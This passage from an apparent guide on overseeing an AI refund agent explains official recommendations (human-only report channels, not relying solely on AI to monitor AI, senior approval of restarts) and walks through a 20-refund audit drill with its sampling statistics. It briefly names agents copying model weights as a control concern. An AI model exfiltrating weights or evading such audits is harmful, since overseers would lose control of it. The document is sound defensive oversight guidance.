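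The agencies also want organisations to have a channel for reports from outsiders. The refund service's orchestrator reads the support inbox, so it would receive complaints about itself and might treat them as refund requests. The shop needs an address for these reports that only people read.

Johnson's account of the guidance includes two more recommendations that suit a deployer. Companies should not rely solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks. At the shop, Petrie will be under pressure to clear the queue, so someone senior to her could approve the restart. Much of the technical advice, such as preventing agents from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), matters less to a shop that rents its models from a supplier.

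### Rehearsing an audit with 20 refunds

The agencies recommend drills, and a small one can test the records without waiting for an incident. It needs no special software.

1. List past refunds from the payment company's statement. A refund that never entered the audit trail can't come up in a draw from the trail.
2. Use a random number generator to pick 20.
3. Give the records to someone who neither built nor runs the service, such as the accountant, and let nobody on the staff help.
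4. Allow half an hour for each refund. The outsider answers the five audit questions and notes which record supports each answer.
5. Have a second person check the answers against the order database, the statement and the approvers' own recollections. Any refund with a missing, wrong or unsupported answer is a failure.

The shop should agree on what counts as a failure before the draw, or someone will be tempted to excuse the difficult cases. The whole exercise takes the outsider about ten hours.

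Suppose the outsider finds 0 failures. If a share p of all refunds would fail, and the draw is random, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)²⁰

| Refunds that would fail | Chance of 0 failures in 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 14% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.3% |
| 50% | About one in a million |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against large gaps like those in the prototype's log, where no action had a complete responsibility chain. It is poor evidence that failures are rare. To find the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set the chance to 5% and solve for p:

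p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If none of 20 refunds fails, up to about 14% of refunds could still fail, the same limit as for 20 crash tests without a failure. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 refunds without a failure, about 30 hours' work for the outsider. One failure in 20 raises the limit to about 22%, and three raise it to about 34%.

A random draw can also miss the refunds that matter most, the large ones that need a manager's approval. If these make up one refund in 20, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and the shop would learn nothing about its approval records. The shop should therefore draw a second sample from the large refunds alone. The outsider should also pick some refusals and blocked attempts from the support inbox and the enforcement point's log, since the statement omits them.

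The calculation also assumes that the second person catches every wrong answer. If a trainee approved a refund with Petrie's login, the outsider would name Petrie, and the answer would pass unless Petrie remembered not approving it. The shop can add a few deliberately wrong refunds to a test copy of the records to see whether the outsider notices them. These shouldn't count towards the 20.

A single failure is enough to act on, even without statistics. If the outsider can't tell who approved a $250 refund, the shop should find out why the name is missing and correct the software that writes the record, because filling in the name by hand would repair only that record. It should then draw a new sample of 20 refunds made after the correction.
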